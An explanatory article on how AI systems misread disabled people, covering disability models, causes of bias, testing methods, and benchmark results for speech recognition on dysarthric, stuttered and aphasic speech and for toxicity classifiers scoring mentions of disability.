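# How AI systems misread disabled users and how to test for it

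## What does it mean for an AI system to misread a disabled person?

An AI system misreads a disabled person when its output is wrong, or worse than other people get, because of a disability-related feature of the person or their input. A phone that can't make out a command because a stroke has slurred the speaker's words is misreading the speaker, but one that fails because of noise from a passing lorry is not. AI systems now transcribe speech, moderate online comments, watch students during exams, screen job applicants and help decide which patients a doctor sees first. Nearly all of them use machine learning, in which a program extracts statistical patterns from a large set of examples, called training data, and applies them to new cases. Most of those examples come from people who speak, write and move in common ways.

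### Disability in the medical and the social sense

The World Health Organization's *Disability* (2023) estimates that 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the world's population, have a significant disability. Who such a figure counts depends on the definition of disability. Under the medical model, disability is an impairment, illness or disorder in the individual. Under the social model, which grew out of the disability rights movement of the 1960s and 1970s, it lies in surroundings and attitudes that exclude people. When a wheelchair user can't get up a staircase, the cause is her legs under the medical model and the lack of a ramp under the social model.

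Both models have extreme forms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* describes as the views that the impairment alone, or the environment alone, causes every limitation a person faces. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) reports the criticism that strict versions of the social model play down problems such as chronic pain, which a ramp does not remove. International definitions fall between these extremes. *The promise and peril of AI for disability health equity* (Dalal, Teodoro and Rivas Velarde, 2026) quotes the United Nations convention on disability rights, which describes disabled people as those whose long-term impairments, "in interaction with various barriers", may keep them from taking part in society on an equal basis with others.

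The medical and social models of disability explain the same AI failure differently. Suppose a speech recogniser fails on dysarthria, which is slurred, slow or imprecise speech caused by weak or poorly controlled speech muscles. On the medical model, the problem is the woman's speech. On the social model, the recogniser is the barrier, and she may be disabled when she uses it but not when she talks to a sister who is used to her voice. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a set of test prompts for language models, takes the social view and extends it from buildings to software. That view suits the study of misreadings because a misreading involves both a person and a system, and a developer can usually change only the system. Medical facts still matter to anyone testing a system because, in dysarthria for example, the sounds a person makes depend on which muscles are weak.

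Testers can learn less from a diagnosis than they might expect. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, repeats a saying from the autism community: "When you've met one person with autism, you've met one person with autism." Impairments differ in kind and intensity, they change over time, and many people have several. Kim and colleagues point out that two people may both identify as Deaf and need quite different things from the same product. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) notes that fatigue and the timing of medication can alter a person's tremor within a day, so a touchscreen that recognizes someone's gestures in the morning may fail to recognize them by late afternoon.

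Official records also treat disability inconsistently. Dalal and colleagues describe surveys based on people's own reports of what they find difficult, and social-care files based on who qualifies for a service. Some datasets merge intellectual and developmental disabilities into one category, others separate them, and some health records omit disability altogether.

Research on fairness in AI was late to consider disability. In an opinion piece, *Are we teaching our machines our biases, presumptions and stereotypes?*, the inclusive-design researcher Treviranus (2017) warned that routine data cleaning removes disabled people as "noise". In November 2018, Trewin, at IBM, wrote that the machine learning literature had documented bias by gender, race and age but had not explored disability discrimination. In July 2019, Guo and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, listed the disabilities for which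 each type of AI, from face recognition to chatbots, might fail. They acknowledged that much of the list was conjecture and called for systematic tests of it. In November 2019, after a workshop of disability scholars and AI developers, Whittaker and colleagues published a report warning that adding disabled people to a dataset doesn't settle who decided what counts as normal. Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, interviewed 25 AI practitioners at one large software company and found that its safety and responsibility reviews could still focus on other identity categories and give disabled users less attention.

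### How a misreading arises

The most obvious cause is that a model has few training examples that resemble an unusual input, so its output is not much better than a guess. A common example is a smart speaker that plays the wrong song, or nothing, when someone with dysarthria asks for one. Data cleaning makes this worse by removing outliers. Trewin observes that even when developers keep outliers, a dataset may include too few people with a given type and severity of disability for any pattern to emerge.

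More training data often helps, but only if it includes the behaviour that the model misreads. In *We Count*, a talk from the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, Treviranus described how in 2015 she tried out models for guiding automated vehicles through intersections. She showed them a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards, effectively but erratically. Every model directed the vehicle to drive on, which would have run her friend over. The developers told Treviranus to come back once the models had been trained on more examples of wheelchair users. She did, and the retrained models gave the same output with greater confidence. She attributes this to the new examples, which showed wheelchairs going forwards and so strengthened a pattern that her friend doesn't fit.

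This is an anecdote. Treviranus names no models and gives no counts, the explanation is her own inference, and newer driving systems have replaced the ones she tested. But it shows how a dataset can include thousands of wheelchair users and still not represent the one a car encounters on the road.

In other cases the system detects the difference but misinterprets it. Trewin gives the example of an online test that treats speed as a sign of skill. A blind applicant takes longer because she uses a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud, and the page is not fully accessible. The test records her time correctly but underestimates her skill. Speed here is a proxy, something developers measure when they cannot directly observe what they care about, and disability affects her speed without affecting her skill.

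The same mistake can lead a system to treat a disabled person as a fraudster or a bot. Guo and colleagues say that outlier detection is typically used to find and penalize fraudsters, bots and spammers, and unusual timing is one of its signals. Whittaker and colleagues cite disabled workers rejected by online task platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk because they worked more slowly than average or could not pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from bots. Deleting any record of disability from the system would not have protected these workers, because their timing would still have reflected it.

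An AI system can misread a disabled person even when the input is ordinary, because of associations it has learned. Suppose a woman mentions on a forum, in ordinary English, that she is deaf, and the site's filter holds her comment back. The filter uses a toxicity classifier, a model that scores text for how abusive or offensive it is. The classifier learns from comments that people have labelled, and if words for disability appear often in the abusive ones, those words alone can raise a comment's score. Whittaker and colleagues report a 2019 result from Hutchinson and colleagues, in which a model for moderating conversations rated texts as more toxic when they mentioned disability. That result concerns classifiers from that time.

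It helps to know which cause is at work because the repairs have little in common. Thousands of new recordings of dysarthric speech may improve a transcript, but they won't help a job applicant whose long pauses an interview tool scores as a lack of confidence, since that tool may have transcribed every word correctly. Neither better transcription nor a better measure of confidence helps the woman on the forum.

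### Who bears the cost

In most of the failures that Guo and colleagues list, the product works less well for some people than for others. Users have to repeat commands or abandon tasks, but they usually know that something has gone wrong. Deaf people who read automatic captions may not notice errors, because they cannot check the captions against the sound. Blind people who depend on descriptions of photographs have the same problem. Such errors can be physically dangerous. Kim and colleagues describe an answer that told a blind user to touch a hot pan to find out whether an egg was done.

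A misreading can also contribute to a wrong decision about who gets an interview, a valid exam result or an early place in the queue for treatment. The person harmed is often not the system's customer. Whittaker and colleagues point out that employers license video-interview software, but its mistakes harm applicants, who may not realise that another company's AI is judging them. Employers also have little incentive to find these errors, because they never see the work of the good candidates they turned away.

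An AI system can also portray disabled people in a demeaning way. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a Deaf user asks about careers and receives a list of jobs that Deaf people can have. The system hasn't refused the user anything, and the list might even be accurate, but the answer is insulting. It can also harm other Deaf people, because hearing people who read similar answers may come to see them as fit for only a few occupations. This harm is the hardest to measure. Guo and colleagues think benchmarks could be enough to reveal unequal service and unequal allocation, but that stereotyping and denigration might need qualitative study.

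The same technical fault can do any of these kinds of damage, depending on where a company uses the system. If a smart speaker mishears a sentence, its owner loses a few seconds, but the same error in an automated interview may lose an applicant the job. One can therefore infer little about harm from a model's accuracy figure without knowing what the model is used for.

### Error rates and paired tests

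The basic way to find misreadings is to compare the system's error rate for disabled people with its error rate for everyone else. For transcription, the usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Yes-or-no judgements can be wrong in two ways, which need to be counted separately. A false positive, or false flag, is a warning about someone who did nothing wrong, such as an honest student whom exam software reports for cheating. A false negative is a real case that the system misses, such as an urgent patient whom a hospital's model marks as able to wait.

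Suppose exam software watches 1,000 honest students, 50 of whom have a tremor, and flags 10 of those 50 and 19 of the other 950 for cheating. The false positive rate is 20% for students with a tremor and 2% for the rest. The overall rate is only 2.9%, so reporting that average alone would hide how often the software misreads students with a tremor.

To calculate such rates, a tester has to know who is disabled, and often nobody does. Telling an organisation about a disability carries risks, and many people avoid it. Trewin notes that US law bars prospective employers from asking applicants about disability. Rates for disabled people as a whole can also hide the exclusion of people with particular disabilities. In Trewin's example, 1,000 people apply for a job, 50 of them disabled, and a system picks 20 to interview. Equal selection rates would put one disabled applicant on the list. The system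 could meet that standard by picking someone whose disability had no bearing on the test, and still exclude all five applicants who used a screen reader or magnifier.

A paired test does not need the missing records. The tester takes one input, changes a single feature, such as a mention of disability, and checks whether the output changes. Trewin cites a field experiment by Ameri and colleagues in which employers gave 26% fewer positive responses to cover letters that disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome, although neither condition was likely to affect productivity in the job. The same design works on software and takes few resources to run. Because the two inputs are otherwise identical, a consistent difference in the outputs must come from the changed feature.

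A paired test that adds or removes a disability label is good at catching learned associations, but it can miss rare inputs and misused proxies entirely. *What Is the Point of Fairness?* (2019) criticises the statistical sense of fairness, which largely means that similar cases "separated only by the presence of disability" get the same outcome. Few real cases are separated only by that. A man who stutters sends in different audio from his neighbour's, and adding the word "stutter" to the neighbour's recording would not reproduce the difference. A blind applicant's test differs from a sighted applicant's in its timing, and perhaps in which questions she could reach. A system could therefore pass a paired test without a fault while failing most of the disabled people who use it.

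An unchanged output doesn't prove fair treatment either. If an applicant gets ten minutes whether or not she mentions using a screen reader, the system passes the paired test, but the time limit shuts her out. A chat assistant should change its answer when someone asking how to fry an egg adds that she is blind. So a tester has to decide beforehand which differences the system should ignore and which it should act on.

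The simple version of the test is hardly possible for speech, because no one can record the same person saying the same sentence at the same moment both with and without dysarthria. The tester instead has to collect recordings from many speakers, establish what each one said, and compare the error rates.

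## How often does speech recognition fail on atypical speech, and why?

Researchers have measured misreadings more thoroughly in automatic speech recognition (ASR) than in any other kind of AI system. They have transcribed recordings from over a thousand people with known conditions, though most are in English and one widely used set has only eight disabled speakers. Error rates range from about 1% for some people with mild dysarthria to more than 50% for people with severe dysarthria. Training on similar voices can roughly halve these error rates.

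### Counting errors

To calculate the word error rate (WER), a program lines the transcript up with a reference, normally the work of a person who listened to the recording, and finds the smallest set of changes that would turn one into the other. Then

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference.

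*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an Apple study of stuttering, gives the example of someone who wants to say "Add apples to my grocery list". The speaker says the first word as "a- a- add", and the recogniser outputs "had had balls to my grocery list". The reference contains the six words the speaker intended, whereas a verbatim one would also include the two false starts. One "had" is an insertion, and there are two substitutions, "had" for "add" and "balls" for "apples". With no deletions, the WER is 3/6, or 50%. (Lea and colleagues count two insertions and one misrecognised word, which gives the same total.) Four of the six words are right, but the request to add apples is lost.

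### Sound and expectation

A recogniser combines two kinds of evidence. Its acoustic part cuts the audio into slices of a few hundredths of a second and estimates which speech sounds each slice contains. Its language part assigns probabilities to sequences of words, so that "grocery list" beats "grocery lisp" even when the two sound alike. A search procedure, the decoder, then looks for the best combination. In a traditional recogniser that means choosing the word sequence W with the highest value of

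P(sound | W) × P(W)

The left-hand factor measures how well the words fit the audio, and P(W) measures how likely anyone is to say them.

Newer systems merge the two parts. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) sorts current recognisers by where their knowledge of language comes from. The simplest have none and map sound straight to letters. Whisper, a free model that OpenAI released in 2022, learned which words tend to follow which from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. It writes its transcript piece by piece, basing each piece on the audio and the text so far. The newest recognisers pass the encoded sound to a large language model that has already learned from huge amounts of text.

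Slurring makes consonants less distinct and shifts vowels, so the same stretch of sound fits several words about equally well, and the language part of the system chooses among them. Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons (2025), in *WhisperD*, found the same effect in people with dementia, whose pronunciation can also be unclear. Whisper transcribed their "bureau" as "biro", "b-roll", "pure" and "do you roll?". These are all ordinary English, so a reader who sees only the transcript has little reason to suspect an error.

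Speech recognisers tend to transcribe repeated syllables as separate words. The first syllable of "be- be- become" sounds like a complete word, and developers train recognisers largely on speech without such repeats. Lea and colleagues report "vocabulary" turning into "vocab cab Cavaleri". In their recordings of 41 people with moderate or severe stutters, 80.9% of the errors were inserted words and 1.6% were deletions. Word error rate (WER) rose with the rate of repetitions, and the rank correlation was stronger for part-word repetitions (0.85) than for whole-word repetitions (0.60). They found no significant link between WER and prolonged sounds or blocks, the pauses in which a speaker is trying to start a word and can't.

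A voice assistant may treat a long pause as the end of a command. A model like Whisper may fill the pause with words the speaker never said, because silence gives the decoder no acoustic evidence and it predicts text only from patterns learned in training.

### Eight commercial services on dysarthric speech

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) tested eight services on TORGO, a public set of recordings from 2012. Four of the services are conventional recognisers, and four are multimodal language models, which are general-purpose chatbot models that accept audio as well as text. TORGO has eight speakers with dysarthria, five with cerebral palsy and three with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Alsayegh and Masood sent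 the 732 recordings with at least three words to every service on 17 and 18 September 2025, using default settings.

| Service | Mild (2 speakers) | Moderate (2 speakers) | Severe (4 speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
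| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

These are average WERs, with each recording capped at 100%. The cap matters because a recogniser can insert any number of words. Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence, an uncapped WER of about 50,000%.

For the two mild speakers, most services did as well as they do on typical speech, where WERs below 5% are normal. For the four severe speakers, every service got more than half the words wrong. Across the eight services, 9.9% of the severe recordings were transcribed perfectly and 27.8% reached the 100% cap on WER, so a user would find that some sentences work and others fail completely. One severe speaker had an average WER of 49.3% and another 77.5%. With only four people in the group, replacing one of them could move the group's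 average by several points.

On severe speech, the multimodal models did no better than the conventional recognisers, even though they are much better at predicting what people are likely to say. When the acoustic evidence is poor enough, a strong language model produces a fluent but wrong sentence. GPT-4o turned "The misguided souls have lost their way" into "The soldiers have lost." It also switched languages, turning "Usually minus several buttons" into "Lygau mae sawl bacyns", which looks like Welsh. Something similar happened in 38 of the 284 severe recordings for GPT-4o and 54 for GPT-4o Mini.

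That drift explains why prompting had mixed results. When Alsayegh and Masood added a written instruction to transcribe the English speech verbatim, WER on severe speech fell from 60.1% to about 53% for GPT-4o and from 66.0% to about 55% for GPT-4o Mini. A short instruction did nearly as well as a long one explaining that the speech might be slurred and slow, which suggests that the improvement came mainly from the word "English". The Gemini models had hardly drifted without the instruction, and adding it did not consistently improve their results. On moderate speech, the long prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's WER from 22.5% to 27.1%.

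Clinical detail seems to help just as little. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) reports an experiment with two more recent models, Voxtral-Small and Gemma-4-E2B, on 11,218 recordings that clinicians had rated for features such as imprecise consonants. When fine-tuned to use descriptions of these features, Voxtral-Small performed as well with a false description as with a true one, and Gemma-4-E2B performed almost as well with a false one. A description of a speaker's consonants as imprecise evidently doesn't help a model identify which consonants the speaker said.

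TORGO has been public for more than a decade, so some of the services in the table may have trained on it, which would make their scores misleadingly good. The error rates are also from September 2025, and both OpenAI and Google have released newer models since then. However, the steep rise in errors from mild to severe appears in all eight services and in every data set below that separates speakers by severity.

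### The Speech Accessibility Project challenges

*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports a winning WER of 8.11%, far lower than the error rates on TORGO. The Speech Accessibility Project, at the University of Illinois, collects English recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a past stroke. The challenge used about 415 hours of recordings from 524 speakers. Teams trained their recognisers on some of these speakers, and the organisers tested the recognisers on others, whose recordings stayed on a private server. Twelve of the 22 teams beat the baseline of 17.82%, set by Whisper large-v2 with no extra training.

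The error rates of 8% and more than 50% differ mostly because the TORGO figure covers only severely affected speakers, while the challenge figure covers everybody. Weighting Alsayegh and Masood's results by the number of recordings in each severity band gives Whisper large-v3, without extra training, a WER of about 27% for TORGO as a whole. The same model, also without extra training, had a WER of 22.8% on the challenge's final test. The two studies average their scores slightly differently, but the results are close enough to show that the two collections are comparably hard for an off-the-shelf recogniser. The winning team reached 8.11% by starting from a different public model and training it on hundreds of hours of atypical speech.

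The challenge average is also weighted towards people who are easy to understand. About 76% of the test audio came from people with Parkinson's disease, because the project recruited only them for most of the recording period. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) reports that speech-language pathologists' intelligibility ratings for the challenge recordings cluster heavily at level 1, minimal impairment, on a seven-point scale. The organisers also scored leniently, comparing the output for each recording with two references, one with disfluencies and one without, and keeping the lower error rate.

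Even so, the winning system made far more errors for some people than for others. Its WER for people with Parkinson's disease, averaged by speaker, was 9.61%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Because WER can't be negative, a spread that wide means that a minority had error rates several times the average. For people with ALS, the average was 5.05% and the standard deviation was 3.3 points.

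The second challenge, SAPC2, corrects much of this imbalance. Only 13 of the 193 speakers in its hidden test sets have Parkinson's disease. Speech Accessibility Project (2026) announced in August that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had accepted SAPC2 as one of 16 competitions. The project now ranks entries by character error rate (CER), which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words, because it says CER agrees better with human judgement. It has also added a track for live transcription.

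*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) gives official scores for the first of the two hidden test sets. The organisers' baseline had a CER of 15.26% and a WER of 21.53%, while the team's best entry had a CER of 7.81% and a WER of 11.69%. When the paper was written, the organisers had not released results for the second set, which decides the prizes. The 11.69% is therefore one team's score and may not be the best. SAPC2 has far more speakers with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and stroke, the conditions on which recognisers do worst, so the score does not show a decline from the earlier 8.11%. The team's later live entries ran on ordinary processors with a combined median delay of about 0.9 seconds and a CER of around 8%, so speed no longer looks like an obstacle.

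### Stuttering, and the device that stops listening

Voice assistants often stop listening before people who stutter have finished speaking, a failure that a WER on complete recordings can't capture. In 2022, Lea and colleagues surveyed 61 people who stutter in the United States, and about 41% said that voice assistants cut them off often or always. One described the effect: "It creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse."

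Endpointing is the process of deciding when the speaker has finished. After the wake word, the device starts transcribing while a separate model, the endpointer, examines the audio in short frames and estimates for each one how likely the command is to be complete. The estimate depends on how long the user has been silent and how likely the latest word is to be the last, so a pause after "set a timer for" should count for less than the same pause after "set a timer for five minutes". Once the estimate passes a fixed threshold, the device sends the text to the software that works out what the user wants and stops listening, so it misses anything the user says afterward.

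Apple set the threshold for its endpointer, the component that detects when a speaker has finished, so that it cut off 3% of commands from the general population. On recordings of 41 people with moderate or severe stutters, it cut off 23.8% of commands, and for seven of them it cut off more than half. Cut-offs rose most clearly with the rate of blocks, which the endpointer can't easily distinguish from the silence at the end of a sentence.

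A higher threshold reduces cut-offs but makes the device slower to respond. When the researchers chose a threshold to suit people with mild stutters, the endpointer cut people off on 4.9% of commands, a 79.1% reduction, and the median wait after a command grew from 0.45 to 1.67 seconds. A threshold suited to severe stutters reduced cut-offs to 0.8% of commands but increased the wait to 3.1 seconds. No single setting will suit everyone, which is a good reason to let users choose their own. A button that the user holds down while speaking avoids the trade-off, and all 27 people in the survey who had used one rated it useful or better.

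Lea and colleagues recorded 91 people who stutter saying assistant commands and made-up text messages. As with TORGO, transcription errors increased with severity, from a WER of 4.8% for people with mild stutters to 13.6% for moderate and 49.2% for severe stutters. The researchers then tried two fixes on recordings from the 41 people with moderate or severe stutters, whose WER averaged 25.4%. They first changed the decoder's settings to give more weight to the language part, P(W), and to penalise inserted words more heavily, which lowered the WER to 12.4%. They then also deleted filler words and immediate repetitions from the transcripts, unless a language model rated the repetition as natural, as in "we had had many discussions". This lowered the WER further, to 9.9%.

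Stronger expectations help here because most people who stutter eventually say the whole word, so the audio contains the correct sentence along with some extra fragments. In severe dysarthria, the sounds themselves may be missing, and the same adjustment could produce more sentences like the one about the soldiers. The repairs also didn't help everyone who stutters. Among the 41 people, the share with a WER below 10% rose from 48.8% to 65.9%, so about a third still had a WER of 10% or more.

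These results are out of date for Apple's products, since the models date from 2022 or earlier. Recognition of stuttered speech was already improving on its own. When the researchers ran the same recordings through archived Apple models, the word error rate fell from 29.5% with the autumn 2017 version to 19.9% with the spring 2022 version.

Researchers have since used large language models to correct transcripts. *STEAMROLLER* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses several copies of GPT-4o to propose corrections and another to judge them. On recordings of people who stutter, this cut the word error rate (WER) of a small version of Whisper from 21.5% to 15.4%. In Mandarin, it cut the WER of a recogniser called SenseVoice from 41.9% to 21.7%. In a test with 23 people who stutter, those with moderate or severe stutters benefited more than those with mild ones. The system takes about three seconds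 to process a short piece of dialogue, which is slow for a phone call.

### Models that answer speech directly

Some newer assistants answer a spoken question without first transcribing it, so there may be no transcript to score. *VOCALBENCH-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) instead measures whether disfluencies make the answers less accurate. It uses 2,300 factual questions, converted to synthetic speech with disfluencies inserted, such as "What is the ca-ca-capital of France-France?". The score for each of 22 models is its accuracy on the disfluent questions divided by its accuracy on the fluent ones, so 1.00 means no loss.

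Repetition lowered scores more than pauses or filler words did. The smallest models averaged 0.68 on repetition, the middle group 0.76 and the largest 0.83. On pauses, they averaged 0.87, 0.90 and 0.92 respectively. A pipeline in which Whisper transcribed the question and GPT-4o answered it scored 0.83 on repetition, the same as the largest speech models. It averaged 0.95, better than nearly all of those models, across all nine kinds of disturbance, which included background noise and speakers correcting themselves.

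Kimi-Audio, one of the strongest models, had a ratio of 0.87 on repetition, but it answered only 45.5% of the fluent questions correctly, so it got about 40% right with repetitions. The human score of 0.97 that Liu and colleagues print beside the models' scores isn't comparable, because the people only judged whether the meaning was clear and didn't answer the questions. The benchmark's largest weakness is that nobody who stutters took part. A program inserted the repetitions and silences at random, whereas people who stutter block on particular sounds, often with audible strain. The benchmark is decent evidence that repeated syllables cause errors in speech models of 2025, but weaker evidence of how often a person who stutters would get a wrong answer.

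### Text that nobody spoke

Most recognition errors bear some relation to the audio, but Whisper also hallucinates words or whole sentences that have no basis in the recording. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues studied these hallucinations in *Careless Whisper* (2024), using recordings from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and comparison speakers who don't. Aphasia is a loss of language ability, usually after a stroke, and people who have it often pause for a long time to find a word.

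The researchers split the audio into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds, ran them through Whisper and checked the results by hand. Healthcare Brew (2024) reports that 187 segments, about 1.4%, contained hallucinations. At that rate, a half-hour interview would contain two or three such segments. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinations harmful because they described violence, invented associations or implied false authority. In one of their examples, a speaker describes a boy who was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed the sentence correctly, then added text about a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people. Someone reading a medical record or police interview would have no reason to suspect that the patient or witness never said the added words.

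Hallucinations were more common for speakers with longer stretches of silence, and Whisper's design may explain why. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, explain that Whisper has no separate speech detector. Its decoder both writes the text and estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech. Whisper discards the segment only if that probability is high enough. Otherwise, the decoder writes plausible text. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that the same phrases recurred often enough to list the most common ones and filter them out.

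Later versions of Whisper still have this problem. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested Whisper large-v3 on clips of everyday noises that contained no speech. It produced text for 44% of the clips in one collection and 76% in another. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) adds that most production systems still use Whisper, and that developers have trained other recognisers, such as Distil-Whisper, on its output, which can pass the problem on to them.

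Several fixes work, at least partly. In *CrisperWhisper*, Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) retrained Whisper large-v2 to transcribe verbatim and included some clips of pure noise with empty transcripts. They then tested the new model on the AphasiaBank files in which Koenecke and colleagues had found hallucinations. It produced no harmful hallucinations, but it got stuck repeating itself on 10 recordings. The researchers removed these loops by deleting words shorter than 50 milliseconds. This is the most direct test of a fix on disabled speakers, but it covers only files that had caused trouble for the older model, so it can't rule out new hallucinations in other recordings.

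Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed Whisper's internal calculations instead, without retraining it. On the two collections of noises, the share of clips with invented text fell to 8% and 3%. But the altered model also discarded some real speech, between 0.4% and 10% of clips depending on the version of Whisper and the test set. They measured this on audiobook readers, who speak clearly and at a steady volume. Akinrintoyo and colleagues had already found that unmodified Whisper sometimes output nothing when people with dementia spoke quietly. A stricter filter could easily make that worse, so anyone who installs one ought to test it first on people with weak voices.

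Changing the architecture may help more than any patch. Ginjala and colleagues added silence to ordinary recordings, up to three quarters of their original length. Whisper's error rate rose almost in step with the length of the silence, but the error rates of Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen, two newer designs that use a large language model as decoder, hardly changed. Granite, another new design, did get worse, and the researchers suspect that it compresses the audio too heavily. The study compared accents and ethnic groups and included no disabled speakers. But aphasia and stuttering also produce long gaps in mid-sentence, and rerunning the AphasiaBank study on these models would take little effort.

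### What extra training achieves, and for whom it fails

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing speech recogniser on a smaller, specialised set of recordings. It needs little material. Akinrintoyo and colleagues fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper model on 11.4 hours of speech from people with dementia, and its word error rate on speakers absent from the training data fell from 39% to 24%.

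Nguyen and colleagues had about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 speakers with the five conditions that the Speech Accessibility Project covers. To see who benefits from fine-tuning, they took 124 people absent from the training data and grouped them by how badly off-the-shelf Whisper transcribed their speech. The table shows each group's character error rate (CER) before and after fine-tuning Parakeet, a different public recogniser. The test sentences were also absent from the training data.

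| Group | Speakers | Before | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| Moderate | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| Severe | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| Very severe | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

People with the highest error rates gain the most from fine-tuning, in both percentage points and proportion, but their error rates remain much higher than everyone else's. A text message with three in ten characters wrong is often unreadable, and Nguyen and colleagues say nobody has tested whether recognisers are usable in practice at the remaining error rates. Of the conditions, cerebral palsy and stroke had the highest error rates after fine-tuning, at about 8.5% in a smaller panel, but only four people in that panel had had a stroke.

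For new speakers, the fine-tuned model was more accurate on familiar wording, with a CER of 2.58% on sentences from its training data and 6.42% on new ones. Part of the difference arises because the familiar prompts are often short commands, but among recordings of similar length, the CER was still 4.89% on familiar sentences and 8.32% on new ones. A product that scores well on a fixed list of commands may therefore do much worse when someone dictates a letter.

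Fine-tuning can't be relied on for groups whose speech is missing from the recordings, and deaf speakers are the clearest case. TORGO contains speech from people with cerebral palsy and ALS, the Speech Accessibility Project recruits people with its five conditions, and the stuttering and aphasia studies recruit people with those conditions. Some deaf people speak with unusual pitch, rhythm or consonants because they can't monitor their own voices, rather than because of weak muscles. The error rates in these studies therefore can't be applied to deaf speakers, and a developer who wants to claim that a recogniser works for them will have to record deaf speakers.

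The remaining option is to adapt the recogniser to one person. Alsayegh and Masood cite older work in which this removed about 37% of the errors. They also point out that it is demanding for the user, who has to make recordings before the system is of any use, possibly when speaking is tiring. For someone with ALS, whose speech keeps changing, the recordings may soon be out of date.

Nguyen and colleagues' results give an idea of how much such recordings might help. When a person repeated a sentence they had recorded for training, the CER was only 0.75%. For the 30 people on whom the model did worst, it was 5.84% on their own repeated sentences and 29.03% on new ones. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers picked these 30 by the model's errors, and both sets of recordings came from the same sessions. But it suggests that a person with very severe dysarthria could record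 a set of household commands and have a recogniser get most of them right, though free dictation would still fail.

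## Do text classifiers misjudge writing by and about disabled people?

Text classifiers misjudge writing about disability in two opposite ways. Some have given harmless sentences high scores for abuse because the sentences mentioned deafness or mental illness, and some have given low scores to remarks that disabled people find hurtful. The evidence is weaker than for speech. Much of it comes from invented test sentences, the fullest comparison with disabled people's judgement uses only 200 comments, and most of the models are now out of date. Researchers have also warned that automated essay scoring could be unfair to disabled writers, but the warnings described below include no measurements.

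### How a neutral word gets a high score

Perspective, the best-known toxicity classifier, comes from Google's Jigsaw unit, which defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to bring its score for each comment, a number between 0 and 1, closer to the rating people gave it. The ratings don't show which words made a comment toxic, so "deaf" gets a high weight if that reduces the model's errors. After training on a large collection of comments (Jigsaw based one public competition on about two million), the model can score comments that nobody has rated. A website then chooses a threshold and either hides comments that score above it or sends them to a moderator.

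*Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) reports some of the scores that Perspective gave at the time. All the authors worked at Google.

| Who the sentence mentions | "I am…" | "I will fight for…" |
|---|---|---|
| Person or people with mental illness | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Deaf person or people | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Blind person or people | 0.39 | 0.29 |
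| Person or people, no disability | 0.08 | 0.14 |

"I am a tall person" scored 0.03, so an extra adjective doesn't raise the score by itself.

The effect was much smaller in longer sentences. Hutchinson and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from Reddit that contained "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases for a disabled person. Phrases that American style guides recommend, such as "a blind person", raised the score by an average of only 0.007, while phrases the guides advise against, such as "a sight-deficient person", raised it by 0.057. Even with recommended wording, some types of disability had a larger effect than others. The effects in the table are probably larger because a short sentence such as "I am a deaf person" contains few other words that could influence the score. If so, people who state their disability briefly and plainly are the most likely to be wrongly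 flagged.

The training data offers a fairly good but incomplete explanation for the high toxicity scores given to mentions of mental illness. Hutchinson and colleagues examined 405,000 public comments labeled for mentions of disability. Raters had called 21% of the comments about mental illness toxic, compared with 8% of comments overall. A model given only whether a comment mentioned mental illness would make the smallest errors by predicting about 0.21 when it did and 0.08 when it didn't. The classifier's score of 0.62 is about three times 0.21, so the share of toxic comments can't be the whole explanation. Comments about mental illness also tended to mention homelessness, guns and drugs.

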